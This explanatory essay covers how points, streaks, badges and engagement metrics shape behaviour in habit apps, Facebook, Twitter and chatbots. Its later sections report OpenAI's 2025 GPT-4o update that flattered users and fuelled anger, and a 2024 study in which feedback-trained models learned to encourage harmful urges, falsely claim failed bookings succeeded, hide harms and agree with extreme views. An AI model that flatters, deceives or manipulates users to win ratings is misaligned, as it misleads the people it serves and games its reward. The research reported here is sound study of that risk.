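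An attendance count or a patience score doesn't measure how people feel about having their results shown to others. Suppose an app shows three friends each other's weekly scores of 90, 70 and 50. The friend with 90 would pay $4 a week to stay on the board, the one with 70 doesn't care, and the one with 50 would pay $4 to come off it. The gain and the loss cancel, so the board motivates people without making the group worse off overall, although one friend benefits and another is harmed. If shame hurts more than pride pleases, and the third friend would pay $10 to come off, the group is worse off by $6 a week.

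The board might still be worthwhile. If each friend's better behaviour is worth $3 a week to the people around them, the board produces $9 of benefit and a net gain of $3, before counting the effort the friends put in. If it is worth only $1 each, the benefit is $3 and everyone together is $3 worse off. The average score rises in both cases, so the company can't tell them apart without asking users about the cost.

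Public scores hurt the people a patience app is meant to help. In the gym studies, the students who gained from the required visits were those who had rarely exercised, and a public list of visits would have embarrassed them at the start. Low scorers can escape embarrassment by deleting the app, which also raises the average score of the remaining users.

A man who has been cruel to his son may deserve to feel ashamed, but a low score on the leaderboard is poor evidence of cruelty. A man with a low score may have practised on harder messages than his friends did, or had a worse week.

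A *Replication Report* reran the analysis of the classroom, laboratory and online charity experiments and reproduced the original results. It did not cover the YMCA trial.

### From gym visits to kindness

Exercise and energy use are convenient to study because a card reader or a meter can record them and the motive hardly matters. The power grid benefits equally whether people use less electricity to save money or to protect the climate. Motive matters more for kindness. A grandmother who learns that her grandson has been phoning for points may enjoy the calls less, even if he says the same things. Honesty raises the same problem and is also hard to record, since no device counts the lies a person could have told but didn't.

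Patience may also be less likely than exercise to become a habit. A student who keeps exercising gets fitter, so each gym visit becomes a little easier, but the rewards of patience depend on other people. One user's sister may respond warmly to calmer messages, while another user's colleague may notice that he no longer objects and start leaving him the worst shifts. The second user has less reason to stay patient once the points stop.

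Of the behaviours in these trials, collecting a child on time is the closest to a virtue, because it takes some consideration for the teacher who would otherwise have to wait. It is also the one where a small fine did damage that persisted after the fine ended, in both Haifa studies. However, the Haifa parents had no say in the fine and learned of it from a notice board. People who download a patience coach have asked for help, so they are more like the Asnières parents who sat on the working group, at least until the company changes what earns points without asking them.

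## Studies of streaks, badges and points in habit apps

Most habit apps use streaks, badges and points rather than payments or fines. These features cost the company almost nothing, and a patience app would probably use them too. Researchers have studied them mainly on sites for programmers and in learning apps.

### What each feature counts

A streak is the number of days in a row on which a user has done some minimum, such as one lesson. A badge is a token that a site awards for doing something a set number of times. Users earn points for each completed task, and a league ranks them by their points. On the language app Duolingo, for example, each league table lists 30 randomly chosen users and restarts every week. Users who rank high enough move up a league, and low scorers can drop down.

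Each feature makes a different shortcut attractive. In the patience app, the shortcuts might look like this:

| Feature | What it counts | Cheapest way to score |
|---|---|---|
| Streak | Days in a row with at least one reply | One easy reply before midnight |
| Badge | Replies, up to a set total | Short replies to mild messages until the badge arrives |
| Points | Completed exercises | Repeating the exercise that pays most per minute |
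| League | Points compared with 29 other users | Doing any of this for longer than they do, or cheating |

A user with a 200-day streak may have formed a habit because of the counter, or she might have practised every day without it. The company's logs look the same in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart only if the feature changes for reasons unrelated to the users.

### GitHub removes its streak counters

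On 19 May 2016, GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, removed two counters from every profile without warning. One showed the developer's current streak of daily contributions and the other showed the longest streak so far. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, treated the removal as a natural experiment. Developers couldn't have prepared for it, so an abrupt change in their behaviour at that date was probably a response to losing the counters.

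The researchers reconstructed the streaks of 433,138 developers from more than 290 million contributions. They left out anyone whose location they couldn't infer, because a streak depends on when midnight falls where the developer lives.

Long streaks became much rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4% of those that began in early 2016 went on to exceed 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those that began in early 2017. Because other things may have changed in that year, Moldon and colleagues also compared streaks that began exactly three weeks before the removal with those that began exactly three weeks after. The earlier streaks lasted significantly longer.

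Some of the lost activity had probably been token effort. In streaks of 60 days or more, developers made only one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% after it. Nobody checked whether those single contributions were any good, though Moldon and colleagues doubt that they were.

They also found that developers did a smaller share of their work at weekends after the removal. To test this, they repeated the analysis as if the removal had happened in other weeks of 2016. No week before the real date produced as large a drop. But the size of the drop is uncertain, because it shrinks from about 10 percentage points to 2.4 as the comparison widens from one week on each side to three. Over a full year, the weekend share fell only from 21.88% to 21.79%. The American Memorial Day weekend also came soon after the removal, when many developers would have been off work.

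The evidence that developers copied their friends' streaks is also mixed. Before the change, 38.6% of developers who had managed an eight-day streak were connected to someone else who had. A year later, 26.5% were, but streaks had become rarer overall, so some of that fall would have happened by chance. A measure of clustering that compares the real network with a random one barely changed for eight-day streaks (0.089 before, 0.091 after), though it halved for 32-day streaks.

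More than 1,600 of the developers had copied a template for a challenge to code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up their streaks within days of losing the counter. Others reached 100 days without it, but many of those stopped before day 105. They could evidently keep going without a public number, but they were pursuing a target with an end date.

GitHub's removal of its streak counters was close to a withdrawal test on a whole population, and it shows that many long streaks depended on the display. It can't show whether the developers who carried on had acquired a habit from the counter or would have coded every day anyway. Answering that would have required observing the counters' introduction as well as their removal. GitHub also left a coloured calendar of daily activity on each profile, so developers could still show off their consistency, though less conveniently.

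### Who speeds up for a badge

Badges end by themselves, because a user who has won one has nothing left to win. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, in *Steering User Behavior with Badges* (2013), modelled what a user should then do. Each user has a preferred mix of activities, including everything they do away from the site. Departing from that mix costs them something, while a badge is worth something once they have it. At every step the user chooses the mix that maximises

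value of badges held + θ × expected value of the next step − cost of departing from the preferred mix

where θ is the chance that they will still be using the site by then. A badge that is 500 votes away is worth little today, since the user may well quit first. When it is ten votes away, it may be worth some extra voting. So the model predicts that users speed up as they approach a badge and return to their old ways once they have it.

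The researchers compared this with records from 2008 to 2010 from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They looked at two badges for voting on other people's posts, including the Electorate badge, which requires 600 votes on questions. On average, users voted much more in the days before they won a badge, then almost immediately fell back to near their earlier rate. Before winning the Electorate badge, they also voted less on answers, which suggests that some of the extra votes on questions replaced votes on answers. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) reports a similar rise and fall for an editing badge on Stack Overflow and two related sites.

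But an average can hide who is responding, and part of the rise is a statistical illusion. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, proved that activity will look unusually high on the day of the badge even if users ignore badges completely. For a badge with a high threshold,

expected actions on the badge day = mean + variance / mean

Suppose a user votes 20 times on a random half of her days and not at all on the rest. Her mean is 10 votes a day and the variance is 100, so the formula gives 10 + 100/10 = 20. This is because she can only cast her 600th vote on a day when she votes, and on those days she casts 20. A chart centred on that day would show her voting at twice her usual rate, even though the badge has no effect on how she votes.

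The illusion can't account for a rise over many days, so the study modeled the votes of 6,916 users who won the Electorate badge between 2017 and 2019, covering the five weeks before and after each win. The badge strongly steered about 21% of them, who cast roughly 15 extra votes a day at the peak and nearly stopped voting afterwards. Another 42% voted at a steady rate, and the other 37% fitted neither pattern well. In a survey of 70 users, 24% gave badges as a reason for taking part in the site, while 87% said they wanted to increase their own knowledge.

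This study does more than any other on these features to identify people who would have persisted anyway. A site that counted badges would credit the badge for the voting of all 6,916 users, although more than 40% of them apparently voted as they would have without it. The evidence of their persistence is also easier to trust than reports from a few keen survey volunteers, because it comes from the logs.

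However, in the model a badge can only raise activity before a user earns it and only lower it afterwards, so the model can't represent a user who became a regular voter because of the badge. It also can't distinguish someone who raced for the badge from someone who had a burst of enthusiasm for other reasons and then lost interest. The strongly steered users almost stopped voting after they earned the badge. This might be crowding out, or they might never have cared about voting. The patience app's developers would face the same uncertainty if a fifth of its users practised intensively for a "100 calm replies" badge and then stopped using the app.

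### Points and leagues on Duolingo

Logs also don't record what users were thinking. In *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning*, Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues (2022) looked for "gamification misuse", which is when people fixate on points and prizes so much that they get distracted from learning. They collected 357 posts and 30,618 comments from nine years of Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 users.

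Researchers sorted the reasons for misuse into active ones, for which users accept responsibility, and passive ones, which push users into misuse, sometimes before they notice.

| Type | Reason | An example from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Competitiveness | Climbed several leagues without caring what the lessons taught |
| Active | Too much playfulness | Treated the app as a game, since nobody gets fluent on it anyway |
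| Active | Challenging the system | Used a paid hacking tool to protest against a change in the points |
| Passive | "Dark nudges" in the design | Dropped out of the top league after scoring 800 points in a week |
| Passive | Compulsion | Did countless lessons without memorizing any words |
| Passive | Herding | Cheated because everyone else in the league seemed to be cheating |

The user with 800 points had a fair complaint. Duolingo described a daily goal of 50 points, or 350 a week, as "extreme", yet someone could earn more than twice that and still be demoted. Users also complained that they could pile up points by repeating old stories, which is the easiest way to win a league but almost useless for learning a language.

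Hadi Mogavi and colleagues grouped the harms under learning, well-being and ethics. One interviewee cheated to climb the leaderboard while learning Chinese, then got most answers wrong when answering honestly, which destroyed the interviewee's confidence. A forum user practised until three in the morning and developed a strained wrist and shoulder. Another interviewee came to see real learning as an obstacle to earning points, which sounds like value capture. The ethical complaints were partly that cheating was unfair to honest learners and partly that children might learn from the leagues that cheating works, which would undermine the purpose of an app meant to teach honesty.

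These accounts show how misuse happens but not how often, because the researchers searched the forums for words such as "cheat" and "useless" and interviewed only people who had already misused the features. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell whether the Chinese learner would have made better progress without a leaderboard or given up early.

Users suggested sensible fixes, including fewer points for repeating old lessons and an option to turn off leagues. A patience app could adopt both.

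### When users keep their own score

Duolingo can at least check whether an answer is correct, but an app meant to build character often can't observe the behaviour it is trying to improve, so it may have to rely on users' own reports.

Habitica is a task manager built as a game. Users list their tasks, tick them off, and receive rewards or punishments. Diefenbach and Müssig (2019), in *Counterproductive effects of gamification*, interviewed one user in depth and identified seven ways the game worked against its purpose. They then followed 45 users for two weeks, and all of them experienced such effects to some degree.

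One of the more common problems was that Habitica punished people when they were especially productive, because they were too busy to tick off their tasks in time. Less commonly, users relabelled tasks as "positive habits", which have no due date, to avoid being punished for lateness. People who experienced more of these effects also tended to find the rewards less appropriate, and the effects helped to predict how their motivation changed. The study lasted only two weeks and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the game made anyone more or less organized than they would have been without it. It also can't identify the users who would have done their chores anyway.

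Self-scoring would cause more trouble for patience. A woman who spends her evening calming a family quarrel may forget to log it and lose points. If the app asks how often she lost her temper, an honest "three times" will score worse than a dishonest "never". The app would reward reported patience at the expense of honesty, and the company would have no way to detect the lie.

### Broken streaks and forgiven days

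A weakness particular to streaks is that one missed day resets the count. *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) reports seven studies of what people do after a streak breaks. In one, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating*, participants did three strength exercises and logged them in an app. They then did a fourth, but the app told some of them that it hadn't been logged. When asked to choose another exercise, 66% of those with an intact streak stuck with strength training, compared with 58% of those whose streak appeared broken.

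All the participants had done the same four exercises and knew it, so the gap of about eight percentage points comes from the record alone. The experiment therefore separates the effect of a streak from the persistence of people who have one, at least for a single choice a few minutes later. In another study, on learning Portuguese or Hawaiian, highlighting an intact streak made people more likely to continue than not mentioning it, and highlighting a broken one made them less likely to. Breaking a streak hurt more when people blamed themselves than when they could blame something else, such as a faulty app. Letting them repair the streak reduced the damage.

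Duolingo gives similar reasons for its Streak Freeze, which preserves a streak when a learner misses a day. The company says that losing a streak can be demotivating, and that fear of losing one may stop people from starting. When it let learners hold two freezes at a time, the number of daily active learners rose by 0.38%. It also reports that learners who reach a seven-day streak are 3.6 times more likely to finish their course. This is weak evidence for the effect of streaks, because keen learners are more likely to do both.

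Streaks are harder to interpret when an app forgives missed days. The blog post *It's Quite Hard to Lose a Duolingo Streak* (2022) describes a 3,097-day streak that continued through a month in which its owner missed half the days, including two gaps of five days. Duolingo has also let users restore a lost streak of 30 days or more by doing three lessons in one sitting, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Duolingo is restoring lost streaks for a limited time*. This is kind to a learner who has been in hospital, and it may well keep people practising, but the streak no longer shows how many days they practised. A patience app that forgives missed days should keep a separate record of the days users actually practised, and its developers should use that record to judge whether anything has changed.

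### Streaks that keep people practising

Some good evidence supports the use of streaks. Marissa Sharif, a marketing professor, told Knowledge at Wharton about experiments in which people repeatedly chose between a dull task and something more fun, such as a comedy clip. Some earned a flat 3 cents each time they chose the task. Others earned 1 cent the first time, 2 cents if they chose it again straight away, then 3 cents, but their payment dropped back if they broke the run. People with the rising payments did more of the dull task, even though the flat payments were slightly more generous. The research, published in OBHDP (2025), found the same pattern across six pre-registered studies. These were paid choices in short sessions, so they show how a streak can affect effort while it lasts.

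*Streaks to Success?* (Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial in Peru, which randomly assigned 60,000 primary-school pupils to receive different phone notifications about a maths app, or none, during six weeks of their summer holiday. The app offered 30 optional exercises a week. Three groups received a weekly reminder. One of these also received a message about the pupil's streak of completed weeks, and another also received a personal message that encouraged or congratulated the pupil without mentioning streaks. The third received only the reminder, and the control group received no notifications.

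Without any messages, 5.3% of pupils opened the app at least once. Streak messages raised this by 2.8 percentage points and personal messages by 3.8. Out of every 1,000 pupils who were sent streak messages, about 81 used the app, and about 53 of those would have used it anyway. Random assignment makes that estimate possible, but it can't identify which pupils would have used the app anyway. Among pupils who used the app, the streak group came back in more weeks than the personal-message group, and the two kinds of message had similar effects on total use. The researchers saw no sign that streaks discouraged anyone.

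The app then offered everyone a maths test. Pupils in the streak group scored 0.13 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group, a modest gain. But only about 1,500 of the 60,000 took the test, and streak pupils were somewhat more likely to take it, so the groups may not have been fully comparable. The streak group's scores also weren't clearly better than those of pupils who got the other messages.

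There is better evidence that the practice itself taught pupils something. They didn't know in advance which topic each week would cover. Those who happened to log on in the geometry week later did better on geometry than those who had logged on in other weeks. The same was true for the other topics.

Sudina and Plonsky tested 287 learners of Spanish or French before and after six months with Duolingo. Learners who spent more minutes on the app improved more in writing but not in speaking, and how often they practised predicted their progress more reliably than total time did. This fits the idea behind a streak, but the learners chose how much to practise, and the more determined ones may have practised more often and learned more for other reasons.

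According to Aulagnon and colleagues, the education site Khan Academy retired a streak feature because it worried that streaks broken by bad luck would demotivate students. Yet Khan Academy's *Keeping your streak alive* promotes streaks, reporting that half a million students kept one going in a single week. It says that these students complete more lessons, though they might have done so without the streak.

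### Prayer, gratitude and kindness

An app for prayer, gratitude or kindness could use the same features, but the behaviour it can count is further from what it is meant to encourage. A prayer app can record that a user kept a text open for ten minutes, but not whether she prayed. A user can keep a streak going in a gratitude journal by typing "coffee, sunshine, the dog" just before midnight for the fortieth time. In a kindness app, a user who still needs a good deed for the day may insist on carrying a neighbour's shopping when the neighbour would rather carry it herself.

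It would also be harder to tell who had changed. Many believers already pray at set times every day, so the longest streaks in a prayer app might belong to the users who were most devout to begin with.

Missed days are harder to judge in an app that measures virtue than in one that teaches French. A man who skips his gratitude journal because he is sitting with a friend in hospital has probably done the better thing, but the app resets his streak to zero. A Streak Freeze would preserve his streak, but it would do the same for someone who forgot.

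The Peruvian design could still be used to study kindness. A company could randomize its messages and count how many more people practised because of them. In place of the maths test, it would need a held-out measure of kindness from people who don't know which messages the user received.

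## Platforms that made wellbeing or civility a product target

Habit apps mostly count how much their users practice. Facebook, Twitter and OpenAI have gone further, changing products with huge numbers of users in the hope of making the products healthier or more useful, or the users more civil. Each relied on a measure that was supposed to track a benefit to users, though none scored virtue itself. Much of the evidence comes from leaked memos, anonymous employees and the companies' own announcements, so it covers only what somebody chose to make public.

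### Facebook's points for "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would steer its users toward contact with people they knew and away from passively watching videos. He cited research suggesting this would be better for their well-being, and said he expected time spent on the site to fall. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) found from internal documents that the company also had a commercial motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

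Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a significant comment was worth 30. Facebook adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers, and arranged each user's News Feed to produce as many points as possible.

A hostile comment could count as much as a friendly one in Facebook's ranking. In 2018 BuzzFeed posted a list about things white people say, and it drew 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all the comments counted as significant, they carried the same weight as 480,000 likes before any adjustment. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". Peretti had a business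 interest in the ranking, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from politicians. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the ranking change.

The change worked by the company's main measures. In tests in August 2018, time on the site fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer felt that their feeds had got worse. Survey answers earned no points, so they served as a held-out measure and gave early warning of a problem the points had missed.

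Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook counted every emoji reaction as five likes, whether it was "love" or "angry". Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* rightly objected that their headline made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger for extra weight, but treating the reactions alike still caused problems. In 2019, company data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Zuckerberg had encouraged people to click "angry" to show that they disliked something, although each click could lead Facebook to show similar posts more often. Other users gamed the score by posting comments with just a full stop, which counted as 15 likes.

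In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and, in the same round of changes, stopped counting one-character comments. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, while their activity on the site stayed the same.

An internal team met more resistance when it proposed a broader fix, which was to remove the ranking's boost for posts that people were likely to pass along in long chains of reshares. According to an April 2020 memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning a loss of meaningful social interactions. A measure that Facebook had introduced two years earlier to improve users' well-being was now a reason to turn down a change meant to protect them.

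Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimization to some extent and that Facebook had a team working to limit the damage. Stone's point is reasonable, since the documents concern which posts spread and how publishers responded, and don't establish that anyone became an angrier person. The documents are also a selection, and employees who write memos about a change are often the ones worried about it.

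The case shows the risk of a virtue product counting activity and calling it virtue. A kindness app that awarded points for messages to relatives would have the same weakness, because it would also reward family arguments, which produce many messages.

### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

Facebook also surveyed users on whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) describe in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. Users were more likely to rate a post bad if it had reached many people. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and moved those posts lower in people's feeds.

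In early tests this made objectionable posts less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. In a summary the reporters saw, the team described the results as good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions". So the team tried a second version, which demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. It left more objectionable material in the feed but didn't reduce visits or time spent, and Facebook adopted it.

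Unlike the point system, the survey at least covered what Facebook wanted to improve. The obstacle was a second metric, the number of visits. A fall in visits is hard to interpret because people may have found the calmer feed dull or had fewer arguments to come back and check on. The reporters give no figures for either effect, so outsiders can't judge how much civility Facebook gave up or how many visits it saved. Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne said the company never changes the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people who had talked to the reporters had no authority to make decisions.

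A patience app could easily end up in the same position. Suppose a new version of its coach leads users' colleagues to rate them as more patient, and those users open the app half as often because they need it less. A company that requires every new version to maintain daily visits would reject that version.

Facebook also built a detector for "hate bait", meaning posts that break no rules but attract a flood of hateful comments. It used the detector only on groups, not on the pages that publishers run. Two people familiar with the discussions said Facebook limited it because a wider version would mainly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge, disputed that and said opponents could have hurt a page's reach by filling it with toxic comments. Rosen's objection also applies to scoring users by how other people treat them or rate them. A colleague with a grudge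 could lower someone's patience score by provoking her or lying about her.

### Twitter's prompts to reconsider a reply

Twitter came closest to using a user-virtue metric, because it scored what users themselves wrote. The company wanted to reduce offensive replies, particularly those written in the heat of the moment. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post a reply that a classifier rated as offensive. The user could edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged.

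The experiment ran for six weeks in early 2021 and included 219,052 users who wrote in English. Users entered the experiment the first time the classifier flagged a reply they had written, and Twitter then randomly assigned them to see either up to two prompts a day or none. Before the experiment, five people judged each of 1,929 flagged replies, and for 95% of them, a majority said the reply was toxic.

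Users posted 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. To find out what the revisions were like, the researchers compared 100 of them with the original drafts. If that small sample is representative, 100 prompts turned out roughly like this:

| What the user did | Out of 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| Posted the reply unchanged | 69 |
| Cancelled it | 9 |
| Made it less offensive | 8 |
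| Masked a swear word, for example with asterisks | 4 |
| Made no real change | 5 |
| Edited it in some other way that left it as offensive | 4 |
| Made it more offensive | 1 |

About one prompt in six therefore led someone to withdraw or soften a reply. Over the six weeks, users who saw prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the other group. Both groups sent about the same number of replies in total, so the drop didn't come from users replying less.

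The prompts also seem to have affected what people wrote later. In the prompted group, 4.3% fewer users wrote at least two flagged replies, and 12.9% fewer wrote at least five. (The second figure comes from the paper's table; its discussion section gives 20%.) When people outside the experiment answered a flagged reply, 2.9% of their answers were offensive if the reply's author had seen a prompt, compared with 3.1% if not.

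The prompts continued throughout, so these results don't show how users behave after prompts stop. A user who held back in week five may have become more considerate, or may just have expected another prompt. The prompts also became less effective with repetition, as users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Twitter could have learned more by switching the prompts off for half of the prompted users and following both halves for another month.

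Users could also avoid being flagged without becoming civil. The same classifier triggered the prompts and counted offensive replies afterwards, so masking a swear word might have kept an equally insulting reply from being counted. Users in the prompted group saw about two prompts each and masked a word after about 4% of them, or roughly 0.08 replies per user. The total drop was 0.40 replies per user, so masking after a prompt can explain at most about a fifth of it. But some users may have learned to mask their swearing before any prompt appeared, and others may have switched to polite contempt, which a classifier could easily miss. Human judges saw only flagged replies and revised ones, so nobody knows how common either was.

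Twitter's users had little reason to cheat, since they saw no score, got no reward for being polite, and could post the insult with one tap. Even so, they masked a word in about one reply for every two they made milder. If a patience app awarded points for each clean draft, disguised insults would probably become more common. The experiment is good evidence that a pause can prevent some rudeness, although all three researchers worked at Twitter and the company funded it.

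### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

OpenAI's case involves users' approval of the product rather than their conduct. On 25 April 2025, the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. The company trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

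The resulting model flattered people. When someone jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". More seriously, OpenAI found that the model was fuelling users' anger and encouraging impulsive actions. A patience coach should do roughly the opposite. The company began restoring an earlier version three days after the release. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, we can't tell from this case how much the thumbs data contributed. Controlled training on user approval is better suited to answering that question.

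Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the new version felt slightly off. But its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and it released the version. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) had recommended combining several metrics with qualitative accounts of people's experience. OpenAI had collected both, but followed the metrics when the two conflicted. It has since promised to block a release on qualitative grounds even if the A/B test looks good.

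For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and found details missing from OpenAI's account. The winning version did well in the A/B test partly because users were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI had mentioned only "usage patterns" in a general list of what such tests cover. OpenAI also described the restored version as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates, which included that version, were too flattering. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article, reports that GPT-4o had already been trained on millions of daily comparisons in which users chose the response they preferred. Engineers kept using this kind of data in later updates, although some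 staff had warned against overusing it.

Later research on Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggests why a thumbs-up is a poor guide. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used an LLM judge to search 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025 for any that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or deciding for the user what was right. Severe cases were rare, and only 0.076% of conversations had the potential to severely distort beliefs. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion.

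The Decoder reports that users gave these potentially harmful conversations more thumbs-ups than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on the advice and regretted it, but people who had apparently acted on false beliefs kept giving good ratings. Asking users again after a few weeks, as Anderson and colleagues propose, should therefore catch some bad advice that users first rated highly, but not the mistakes they never notice. Other researchers have run trials to test whether flattery also changes how people treat others.

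### What OpenAI says it wants to measure

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for". It promises to better measure long-term usefulness, not just whether someone liked an answer in the moment. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people return to a useful product.

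That reasoning is sound for a calculator, but less so for a chatbot that flatters its users. The flattering version had also done well at getting users to return daily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent staff a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI may have hoped to do this by making ChatGPT more useful, but a team trying to raise daily users would be slow to release a version that people need less often.

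### Well-being measures disclosed in 2026

Most of the measures that OpenAI disclosed in 2026 grade the model. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) describes tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gives no figures on how real users fared. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) also grades the model's responses, using a benchmark developed with more than 80 mental health experts. The models have improved by such measures. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that GPT-5 cut flattery by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, and that OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. Outside researchers also found that a later model, GPT-5.2, was substantially safer than GPT-4o.

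OpenAI's *LifeVal*, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as finding childcare, comes closer to measuring whether people get the help they want. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed 3,995 people about the help they wanted, and that it has used the benchmark for a year to measure and improve its models. The score is therefore already a target. A high score for choosing a kindergarten suggests that the model chose well, but not that the parents are better off a year later or could make the next choice themselves.

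In October OpenAI reported that teenage users spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. It also said that teenagers took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Without a comparison group like Twitter's, this is weak evidence that the reminders worked, because many of those chats might have ended anyway. On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide or self-harm. OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The company also faces lawsuits over users' mental health, which give it a strong reason to be careful about what it publishes.

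Anthropic has gone further in asking users about their lives. Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,192 Claude users in March 2026, of whom 624 answered again in September. The survey covered life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and how capable people felt. Time spent using Claude had almost no relationship with any of these, but people who said they used AI intentionally tended to score higher.

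An earlier study had a different result. In OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks while researchers randomly varied features such as its voice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so neither finding shows how an extra hour of use a day affects anyone. If time spent is such an unreliable guide to wellbeing, a company can't show that its product is good for people just by reporting that they use it less.

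Over the six months of Anthropic's survey, participants' ratings of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and the drop was three times as large among those aged 18 to 24. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* (2026) notes that many young people start a course or a job in September, which may have made them feel less capable. The survey had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude, and only 28% of the original participants completed the second round. Anthropic therefore can't tell whether the same young people would have lost confidence without Claude.

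## Training experiments with language models rewarded for user responses

Researchers can train a model on user responses and compare its behaviour before and after to isolate the effect of users' ratings, which was impossible with OpenAI's flattering update. Most of these experiments use simulated users, partly because it is hard to justify releasing a model that may learn to mislead real people.

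### Why changing users can pay

A chatbot can raise its ratings by giving people what they like or by changing what they like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the second method with Bob, a user who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later one +100. If leaving Bob alone scores zero, converting him scores the same over two steps and 100 points more over three, so a system that maximizes his total ratings over three or more steps will convert him.

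Judging everything by the values a person starts with is one possible fix, but it would fail someone who begins therapy with unhealthy patterns of thought that he endorses. A therapy chatbot trained on his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Every rule either rewards influence the person may not want or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

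They also point out that welcome influence can produce the same numbers. Suppose a user hates her first patience exercise and rates it −100, then changes and rates each later one +100. She may have grown, but a system trained only on ratings has the same incentive to change her as to change Bob.

### The 2024 experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first controlled demonstration of this problem in chatbots. Their models are old by now, but later researchers have reused their settings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they trained it toward the replies with the best ratings and away from those with the worst, then collected new conversations. They used four settings:

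| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see that | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the bad consequences, so that the user goes ahead |
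| Politics | A user asks about a political topic | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

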